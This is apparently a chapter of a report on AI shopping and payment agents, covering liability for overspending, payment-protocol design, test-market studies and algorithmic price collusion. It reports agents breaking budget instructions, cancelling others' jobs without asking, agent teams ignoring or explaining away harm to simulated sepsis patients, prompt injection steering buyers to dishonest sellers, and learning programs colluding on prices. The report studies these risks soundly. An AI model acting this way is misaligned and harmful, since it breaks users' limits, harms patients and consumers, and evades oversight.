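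### Who pays for a disputed $900 purchase

Suppose a customer connects an agent to her bank account and tells it to buy a laptop for no more than $600. The agent buys one for $900 from an honest shop. The customer notices the next day and objects.

Under the new bank terms, the customer pays the full $900 because the bank treats the order as hers. If Regulation E's caps applied, she would lose $50 if she reported the payment at once, $500 if she reported it after a month and everything if she reported it after three. But she has a laptop, so her real loss may be only the extra $300 or the cost of sending it back. In a case this simple, the shop's returns policy matters more than banking law, though that policy would not help if the agent had sent the $900 to a fraudster.

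The bank bears the rest of the loss, which is $850 if the customer reports it at once or $400 if she reports it after a month. The bank can avoid this by proving that she authorised the purchase, but it usually doesn't have the evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The $600 limit is in a chat log that belongs to the agent's provider. The new terms probably appeal to banks largely because they treat every transaction by an agent as authorised, so the bank no longer has to prove that the customer authorised it.

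The shop could lose the $900 if the customer paid by card and her bank reversed the payment through a chargeback. It would then have to recover the laptop or write it off. The shop has a good defence, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It also did nothing wrong and may not have known that its customer was an agent. Shops that kept losing such disputes would have one more reason to block agents.

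The agent's provider is the only one of the four that could have fixed the fault, but it may be the hardest to hold liable. A human agent who spent $900 against a limit of $600 would have broken the duty to obey the principal. But under the definition of agency that most states use, an agent must be able to consent to act for someone. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025 debated whether this definition could apply to software. They also discussed product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from unreasonably dangerous defects without proof of negligence, but doubted that many customers would bring small claims. A lawyer can cost more than $900, and most online providers require arbitration and restrict class actions, in which many customers with small losses sue together. Wells Fargo's agreement has similar clauses, so a customer who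 blames the bank faces the same obstacle.

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a loss at the lowest cost should bear it. The customer can set a sensible limit, and the provider can make sure the agent obeys it. The bank and the shop can do little about a payment that looks normal. By this standard, the banks are right that they should not pay for every mistake an agent makes, but that does not mean the customer should. A customer cannot fix an agent that ignores its limit, and if she bears the whole loss, the provider has little reason to improve the agent other than the fear of losing users.

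The banks may also find the new terms hard to defend in public. Digital Transactions (2026) compares the issue with the fights over Zelle, a US payment service that fraudsters used to trick customers into sending them money. Public pressure in that case changed assumptions about whether the customer or the bank should pay for the losses. By early December, California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting losses from agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Even the banks' association credits the 1978 protections with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Many people might need similar protections before they trust agents with money.

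### One purchase through three layers

The laptop dispute arises because the agent has a full login and its limit exists only in a chat. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes an arrangement that could have stopped the order before any money moved. They point out that AI has helped to judge payments since the 1980s, when American Express used a rule-based program to assess credit requests, but that it can now start payments too. They propose letting the AI plan a purchase while fixed rules decide whether it may go ahead, and they divide the process into three layers.

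In the intent layer, the agent turns what the customer wants into a precise order. It searches shops, compares laptops, perhaps negotiates with a seller's agent, and proposes a specific model from one shop at $900. The agent can make mistakes in this layer but cannot move money.

The proposal then goes to the authorisation layer, where ordinary software checks it against fixed rules, such as the spending limit in the mandate the customer signed. Here the limit is $600 and the order is for $900, so the software rejects the order or returns it to the agent, which might then propose a laptop at $580.

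The authorisation layer also checks the agent's identity, which payment companies call "know your agent". A digital credential shows which agent is asking and for whom it acts, much as a passport identifies a new bank customer. If the order passes, the agent pays with a token, a stand-in for the card or account that works only under set conditions. Stripe, for example, lets agents use a customer's approved payment methods without seeing the card details. The usual fraud and sanctions checks run at the same time.

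The settlement layer carries out the approved payment through a card network, an instant payment system or a digital ledger. No AI reinterprets the order at this point. Once settlement is legally final, a mistake may be hard or impossible to reverse, so the checks have to happen before then.

Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle, not a description of all existing systems. The principle shows what was wrong with the shared passwords in October. An agent with a password both plans the purchase and gives the final order, and the bank checks only whether the login is valid.

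In March 2026 an agent chose a merchant and bought a book with a tokenised Visa payment, without manual input from the customer. Banco Santander called it Europe's first live payment in which an agent handled every step, according to a blog post by the security company Callsign, *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026). One purchase is enough to show that such payments are possible, but not to estimate how often they would go wrong.

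### What the protocols do

Shops, payment companies and agents from different firms can follow this procedure only if they share technical standards, called agent protocols. Davidovic and Tourpe describe six of them.

| Protocol | What it does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Gives an agent a standard way to use outside data and tools, such as a shop's catalogue | Intent |
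| A2A (Agent-to-Agent) | Lets agents from different makers exchange plans, negotiate and divide up tasks | Intent |
| ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) | Connects a buyer, the buyer's agent and a business | Intent |
| UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) | Standardises the steps from finding and comparing products to preparing an order | Intent and authorisation |
| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | Ties an agent's action to a signed mandate with limits | Mainly authorisation |
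| x402 | Puts payment terms into ordinary web requests, so that an agent can pay for a service as it uses it | Authorisation and settlement |

x402 is named after the web's rarely used error code 402, "payment required". The protocol suits small purchases between machines, such as when an agent pays a few cents to look up a share price. AP2 has an extension for x402 that allows payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers try to keep equal in value to a currency such as the dollar.

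Products were already using several of these protocols in early 2026. OpenAI worked with Stripe to build a checkout inside ChatGPT that ran on ACP and carried a 4% fee on sales completed by agents. Google launched UCP in January so people could buy from retailers such as Etsy and Wayfair without leaving Gemini or its AI search. In April, Davidovic and Tourpe still saw only emerging patterns in such trials, not a settled design. AP2's specification is still at an early stage, at version 0.2.

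Live use has grown since then. Callsign reports that by July Visa was announcing that agents had made purchases at real merchants across Europe. Neither this announcement nor Stripe's figure for holiday orders breaks down purchases by protocol, so it is unclear which standards are used most.

### The instruction gap

A mandate works well for the laptop because the customer signs one limit for one purchase. Many mandates will be broader, since the point of an agent is to save its user from deciding each time. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of an agent that monitors a household's gas tank and arranges a refill from the cheapest supplier.

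Suppose the owner signs a mandate to keep the tank full, with a limit of $900 per refill. In August, a week before the rent is due, the agent finds an unusually low price and spends $900. The order is within the mandate, so it passes every check, but the owner never asked for this particular payment and would have refused it.

Most payment law expects each payment to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legal representative. Under a broad mandate, the customer has authorised only a general type of payment. Existing law does not clearly settle whether that is enough, a problem Davidovic and Tourpe call the instruction gap.

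The instruction gap is one of 11 risks in a table in the IMF note. For each risk, Davidovic and Tourpe list whose actions cause it, whom it harms and whether a market failure justifies government intervention. They trace the gap to account holders who delegate broadly and to agents that pay without a specific instruction. Account holders face unexpected payments, payment companies face disputes and payment systems come under extra strain. In their November terms, the banks try to leave as much of this burden as possible with account holders.

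Other rows in the table cover opaque decisions, untraceable authorisation, unclear liability, cyberattacks, gaps in supervision and the danger of many agents moving money at once. The last column says yes for all 11 rows, so a regulator can use the table as a checklist but not to decide where to start. The table also has no probabilities or sums, which is unsurprising because few people had used the technology when Davidovic and Tourpe wrote.

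Narrower mandates reduce the gap but also make the agent less useful. If the owner has to approve each refill, the agent only reminds her to buy gas. As a compromise, Davidovic and Tourpe recommend requiring approval only for large or risky payments. They note that this can cause problems for businesses, whose payments often depend on one another. If one payment waits for a manager's approval, the firm may run short of cash for the next.

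### When protocols compete

ACP and UCP partly overlap, since both connect a shopper's agent to a shop. If some companies' agents use ACP and others use UCP, a shop that supports only one may be invisible to shoppers whose agents use the other. A large retailer can afford to support both, but a small one may have to choose or pay a platform to do the work.

Rival protocols could also split the audit trail, the records that show what happened in a purchase. In the laptop example, the agent's provider has the conversation, the shop has the order and the payment company has the token. AP2's hash lets an investigator check that the signed limits and the final order belong together. If the agent pays through a system that does not carry the mandate, the investigator has to match the firms' records by time and amount, which may be feasible for one laptop but not for 10,000 purchases in an hour.

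Customers' rights may also depend on how an agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new systems outside the card networks, some of them based on cryptocurrency. The association's members earn money from card payments, so they have an interest in this warning, but the difference in protection is real. Regulation E may not cover such payments, and the new systems may not offer chargebacks. An agent that saves $18 on a $900 laptop by paying in stablecoins may give up its user's best chance of getting the $900 back.

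The protocols may still converge, and some, such as AP2 and x402, are already compatible. Card payments are an encouraging precedent. The organisation that became Mastercard set its rules in 1966, the early rules of the rival programme that became Visa closely resembled them, and many shops now accept both cards. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that industry could write similar private rules for agents, which would bind developers and marketplaces as well as banks and merchants. But the card networks had years to align their rules while their business was still small, and there may be less time to do the same for agents.

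### What a signed mandate cannot fix

Signed mandates and agent credentials would solve much of what the banks complained about in October. A bank could see that an agent was acting, whose agent it was and how much it was allowed to spend. Customers would not have to share passwords, and a bank could cancel one agent's token without locking the customer out. But this works only for agents that use the mandates and credentials. An agent with a password can still log in as a person, and customers will keep sharing passwords if the approved route is slower or their bank doesn't offer it.

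A valid mandate also gives little protection if someone misleads the agent. A prompt injection could steer the agent to a fake shop selling a laptop for $590. The price is below the limit, the agent is genuine and the customer's signature is real, so the order satisfies the mandate. Fraud checks might still catch the shop, as they might for a human buyer.

The agent's maker may also steer it. Davidovic and Tourpe cite personal finance apps criticised for promoting cash advances to users with low balances, even when borrowing would leave them worse off. A shopping agent could similarly favour sellers that pay its maker, while staying within every limit its user had set. A human agent with divided loyalties would normally have to disclose them and obtain the principal's consent. Whether a software agent's maker has the same duty depends on whether agency law applies, which is unsettled.

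Better records do not determine who should pay, either. A mandate helps the customer in the laptop case, because it proves that her limit was $600, but it helps the bank in the gas case, because it proves that she allowed payments of up to $900. Customers who sign broad mandates may be creating evidence that the bank can use against them.

The protocols also don't settle how to stop many agents at once. A bank can cancel the tokens it issued, but a faulty update to a popular agent would affect customers of hundreds of banks. Davidovic and Tourpe argue for "kill switches" at several points in the payment system, with responses ranging from slowing payments to halting them. They advise against a single central switch because it could fail, or an attacker could use it to shut down legitimate payments. Stock markets already have ways to interrupt automated trading, but these rely on regulated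 firms with clear control over the programs. A shopping agent may work across several platforms, none of which fully controls it. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), US federal banking agencies have so far left such agents outside their guidance, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to change that.

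## Test markets run by AI buyers and sellers

Payment rules can stop an agent from exceeding its spending limit, but agents still make too few real purchases to show what happens when many of them deal with each other, so researchers have built test markets. When Visa sent its 22 agents to shop, it had to judge afterward whether each purchase was suitable. In most test markets, by contrast, the researchers know the best available deal in advance, so they can measure how far each agent falls short of it.

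### How close AI buyers come to the best deal

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a town in which agents for 100 customers ordered meals from agents for 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. The team, mostly from Microsoft, used only synthetic data and ran every experiment five times. It also built a version with contractors instead of restaurants.

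An agent's score is the value of the meal minus its price. A meal is worth twice the average price of its dishes if it meets the whole request, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The right meal is worth $22, so an agent that pays $10 for it scores $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the agent scores minus $10. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these scores across all customers. Bansal and colleagues compared it with what the total would have been if every customer had bought from the cheapest restaurant that met the whole request.

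The agents appeared to be better at choosing among suitable restaurants than at finding them. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and page through the results. The commercial models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities, but no better than one who picks at random among the restaurants that meet the whole request.

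When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In Microsoft's summary of the project, Sonnet 4's welfare falls from 1,800 units to 600. These results are discouraging because economists expect agents to help by comparing thousands of offers. However, the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few of the restaurants they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more restaurants did not lead to better purchases.

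### First offers and top rows

One likely reason is that agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. All the models accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third contractor's in 13.3%. Busy people also settle for the first acceptable offer because waiting takes up their time, but an agent loses almost nothing by waiting, so it has less reason to settle.

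The order of search results mattered much less in this market. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each of three identical restaurants about equally often, regardless of its position in the list.

On a shop page, position matters far more. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, they randomly assigned the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Any consistent preference for a position or label therefore had to come from the agent, not from the quality of the products. Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at screenshots of the pages and chose one product per page.

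The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model that gives each product a score and makes its chance of being picked proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which makes the agent *e*^1.224, or 3.4, times as likely to pick a product there as the same product directly below. The figure is about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 also favours the first column, Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and it persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a screenshot.

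Agents favored products with lower prices and higher ratings. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised that rate to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model. From the same 10% baseline, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The agents also made mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude 4.0 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

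For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study in which models chose headphones, found a much smaller effect. Every model nearly always took the first option when prices were equal, but a price difference of 3.2% or less cancelled that advantage for the most price-sensitive models. The difference had to be 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price. For price-sensitive models, then, being listed first may matter little unless prices are nearly equal. The bias was much stronger when the models worked from images, which could be one reason Allouah and colleagues found such large effects.

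Most of these models are now old. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4, on 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five models, all small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, took the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered but made different choices. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. *PriceBench* is the nearest 2026 equivalent of the two older tests, and its results suggest that stronger models no longer choose by list position alone. However, its agents see all the hotels at once, so it doesn't test whether newer models would wait for a second offer.

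### What sellers can gain from predictable buyers

A seller who knows an AI buyer's preferences can tailor product descriptions to them. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent the sales figures for all eight products on a page and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. In three quarters of cases market share didn't change significantly, but in the rest the gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. Only one seller on each page had this help, and if all eight had used it, some of the gains would presumably have cancelled out.

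Bansal and colleagues tested how AI buyers responded to dishonest restaurants. Some restaurants invented credentials or reviews, some spread scare stories about competitors, and some used prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 was virtually immune to these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a stronger form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest restaurant.

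Newer evidence suggests that persuasion works better the more it resembles information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested an unknown brand against an established one with identical specifications, using marketing language only in the unknown brand's description. Claims that looked like evidence, such as test results or customer testimonials, led the three models to choose the unknown brand 50% to 73% of the time. Overt sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, worked only 10% to 13% of the time. An agent that ignores a pushy advertisement may therefore still be swayed by a false certificate, which it often cannot check from the product page alone.

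### How one model's habit becomes a market's

Human shoppers have biases too, but these vary from person to person. One shopper buys the first product she sees, another scrolls down to the cheapest, and a third trusts only reviews, so their biases partly cancel out across a market. Copies of one AI model share the same biases, so the effects add up.

Suppose 1,000 buyers each buy the coffee grinder from one of three equally good shops. If the buyers' habits differ, each shop sells about 333. If all the buyers use agents that behave as GPT-4.1 did with the contractors, the shop that replies first sells about 600 and the slowest about 130. If the agents always take the first offer, the shop that replies first sells all 1,000.

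Sellers then adapt by spending money on speed, because a faster reply wins more customers than a cheaper grinder does. If the slowest shop cuts its price, an agent that has already bought elsewhere never sees the cut. Bansal and colleagues warn of such an arms race, which would weaken the competition on price and quality that agents are supposed to strengthen. Position bias has a similar effect, but it benefits whoever controls the page. If a platform's customers all used one of Kireyev's five models that follow list order, the platform could decide nearly every booking by rearranging the list.

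A bias that many agents share can also change suddenly. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. Sales shifted substantially between products, although neither the products nor their prices had changed. An update to the model behind a popular agent such as Muse could shift sales at many shops at once.

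*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides experimental evidence that tests of single agents can miss correlated behaviour. Nine agents on the same model each decided where to send a request, and the group did best when they split between the options in the right proportion. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. With a model called Sol, the most popular option received 160 of 216 requests when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed. But groups with different numbers completed an average of 7.25 of their eight jobs, while groups with a shared number completed only 5.12 because too many of their agents made the same choice. Different inputs do not always help, since agents using another model, Haiku, chose the popular option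 every time.

Such biases would make a market worse without stopping it. The danger is greater when supply is limited, because agents that all choose the same seller can exhaust its stock or overload its servers while its rivals go unused.

### When one side has the weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test market in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and received $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on the company's chat platform without consulting the employees again. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

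Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from only one run. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Across all 782 deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are statistically significant, and each is about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer got a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect.

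People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A survey this small could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus, so it does not prove that people cannot tell the difference. The participants were also volunteers who knew each other, and Anthropic benefits if customers believe that a better model is worth its price. But the finding is plausible, because a buyer does not see the price a better agent would have got.

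Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had earlier found similar inequality among nine models that haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. Some buyers also broke their instructions by exceeding their budgets, and some sellers did so by accepting less than the goods had cost them.

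Results from more recent models complicate the idea that the stronger agent wins. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) staged 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and total payment with a seller who didn't know the demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that game theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, this delay reduced the possible joint gain by 21% to 34%.

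More capable models made bad mistakes less often. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6% and the strongest in none. How the buyer and seller split the gain depended more on which company made the model than on its capability. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model was also the worst seller against other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the gain.

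*Project Deal* compared two models from a single company, so it could not have found this. Liang and Xu also saw the stronger model do better among OpenAI's models, but the pattern did not hold between companies. If most shops used one company's agents and most shoppers used another's, a small bias in each negotiation could move a lot of money from one side to the other without any single deal looking unusual.

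### One agent each, or one for everyone

In bargaining over price, one side's loss is usually the other's gain. When agents share something scarce, they can leave the whole group worse off. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, published in October, measured how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent instead of a single coordinator that acts for all of them. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five recent models, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. Every task was easy enough for a single agent, so failures reflected poor coordination more than lack of skill. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents that could send each other messages:

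| Setting | What the people share | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | A computing budget too small for all their jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that must test each change before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Clinic | A full calendar that must fit in urgent patients | 84% of cases solved | 71% |
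| Personal assistants | A group food order, reservation or trip | Meets a special request about twice as often | Meets it about half as often |

The personal assistants are closest to commerce. For example, groups of four, eight or 16 people order food together under a spending cap, and one of them has a special request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. In at least 94% of the orders placed, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the message arrived before that agent paid in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

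In the research lab, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Agents on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank others' jobs without asking, but agents on Opus 5 never did. When the researchers added an agent to lead the team, results improved at every team size.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages, because they could already leave notes in the patients' records. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore do well with good rules.

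The coordinator knows what everybody wants, an advantage that few markets could reproduce. Competing shoppers may not want to reveal their budgets to a shared agent, and a single agent that bought for everyone would have great power over sellers. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that agents that meet on their own in a shared space may have no team lead. A rule such as "read your messages before you pay" is more realistic because platforms can impose it on every agent that uses them.

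### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Within one firm, someone can put an agent in charge, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) shows why a firm might need to. The paper compares single agents with teams that shared the same goals, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

The researchers' clearest evidence comes from a medical task. Agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 simulated intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to treat at least 95% of the 28 patients with sepsis and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Even treating only 27 patients, all with sepsis, and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to miss,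 and the researchers measured the share of sepsis patients their program treated.

A team with one manager and eight programmers caught far fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore cannot use a test of one agent, or a team's record on a different task, to predict how safely the team will act.

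Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could also deal with it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In the sepsis task, each programmer wrote one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test all of it on real data. When an agent in a team noticed that the program missed patients, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

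The researchers checked this explanation by controlling for whether any agent in a run had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The single agent's average lead over the team shrank from 24 points to 4, which is no longer statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore accounts for most of the gap in the sepsis task. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

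Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Group chats helped some models but not others, and peer review failed to close the gap even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Results were best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and one programmer also served as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code. A similar arrangement worked best when teams running Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients.

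All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Anthropic also employs two of the researchers. The study takes the single agent's choice as the standard, although a team that catches fewer cases also spends less, which was one of the two stated goals. Still, a retailer might divide its work similarly, with one agent buying stock, another setting prices and a third handling refunds. If customers began returning a dangerous heater, the refund agent could process every return correctly while the buying agent ordered more. The retailer could appoint a safety lead to coordinate the two agents, but agents that belong to different firms have no such manager.

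### What a test market cannot show

Error rates in commercial products could be lower or higher than in these experiments. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost checks that companies build around purchasing software, and Allouah and colleagues told their agents only to choose what would suit a typical person. A product with spending limits and a detailed request from its user should make fewer mistakes. Real sellers, however, have more to gain from manipulation than a simulated restaurant does. They can also refine it for months, while the seller's agent in the mock shop had a single attempt.

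Simulated buyers also do not learn from bad purchases, and in the restaurant market the businesses do not adapt either. A real customer who fell for invented reviews might demand a refund, warn others or switch to a different agent, which would give the maker of the first agent a reason to fix it. *Project Deal* used real goods and real people, but it ran for only one week among colleagues. These experiments can establish that a bias exists and what triggers it, but not how long it would last once people were losing money because of it.

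The test markets also don't show whether agents could bring a market to a halt, which would make the risk systemic. Bansal and colleagues suggest simulating sudden shocks and coordinated attacks in future work, but they ran their own market under calm conditions.

Another gap is that the mock shop and the hotel test set prices at random, whereas simulations of price collusion and stock trading let prices respond to what buyers and sellers do. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore what happens when sellers can react. Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality, and an AI assistant shows each shopper the two that suit them best. The assistant makes the middle firm visible to more people, but the firm doesn't cut its price to attract them, because it would have to charge everyone the lower price. If 60 shoppers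 would pay €100 and another 40 only €50, the firm earns €6,000 by selling to the 60 at €100, but €5,000 by selling to all 100 at €50.

In the model, such an assistant can raise both prices on a platform that sells the two better products. It can also leave some shoppers worse off, even though it ranks the products correctly and their best option has become cheaper. The new comparison draws these shoppers' attention to price, so they switch to a lower-quality product. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper values quality. But a test market with fixed prices would not show either effect.

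## Pricing software that raises prices without an agreement

Long before pricing was automated, economists had explained why tacit collusion can last among sellers who see and react to one another's prices. Software matters because it can monitor rivals constantly and respond within minutes. It is also already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

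### When high prices can last

Suppose only two shops sell the same coffee grinder, and each sets its price once a month. If both keep the price high, each earns a profit of 10 a month. A shop that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 18 that month, but the other shop then cuts its price too. After that, neither trusts the other to keep the price high, and each earns 4 a month.

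Undercutting therefore brings in an extra 8 once and costs 6 in every later month. After two months the shop that undercut is ahead by 22 to 20, and after three it is behind by 26 to 30. Whether the early gain is worth the later loss depends on *d*, the weight a shop puts on the next month's profit. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 10 next month counts as 9 today, and the same profit a month later counts as 8.1.

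Keeping the price high for good is worth

10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*),

and undercutting is worth

18 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + … = 18 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*).

High prices can last if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 10 ≥ 18(1 − *d*) + 4*d*, which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) ≈ 0.57.

At *d* = 0.5, undercutting wins by 22 to 20. At *d* = 0.8, keeping the price high wins by 50 to 34.

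Faster price changes raise *d*, mainly because the market has less time to change between them, whether through a new rival arriving or the grinder going out of fashion. Interest matters less, since few firms discount next month's profit by much. Suppose there is an even chance that the market survives a month unchanged. If the shops change prices monthly, *d* is about 0.5 and undercutting pays. If both change prices daily, all three profits shrink to a thirtieth, which leaves the threshold at 0.57. But the chance that the market survives one more day is 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.98, so *d* is far above the threshold. A shop that undercuts earns its extra profit for a day instead of a month and then faces the same price war.

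This argument shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. Low prices can last too, because if two shops always charge them, neither has a reason to change on its own. To raise prices without talking, each has to guess which price the other will follow, which people find difficult. In early laboratory experiments with human sellers, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though Calvano and colleagues note that later experiments were less clear-cut.

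High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly designed program may also charge too much. Economists therefore look for a pattern of reward and punishment, in which a seller refrains from undercutting its rivals because they would retaliate.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs could find such a pattern by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. In their main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so each program had 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program moved one score towards the profit it had just earned plus the discounted value of the best score in the new situation. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the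 price with the highest score. Nobody told it to cooperate, and it could not send messages.

The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for what a monopolist would earn. Across 1,000 simulated markets, the two programs averaged 85%. In the grinder example, that would mean a profit of 9.1 a month instead of 4. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

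To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. The programs also responded to *d* roughly as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered *d* to 0.35, below this market's threshold of about 0.4, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. Much of the remaining gain could come from the programs having only 15 prices to choose from. These tests are good evidence that the programs had learned to collude and were not just pricing badly.

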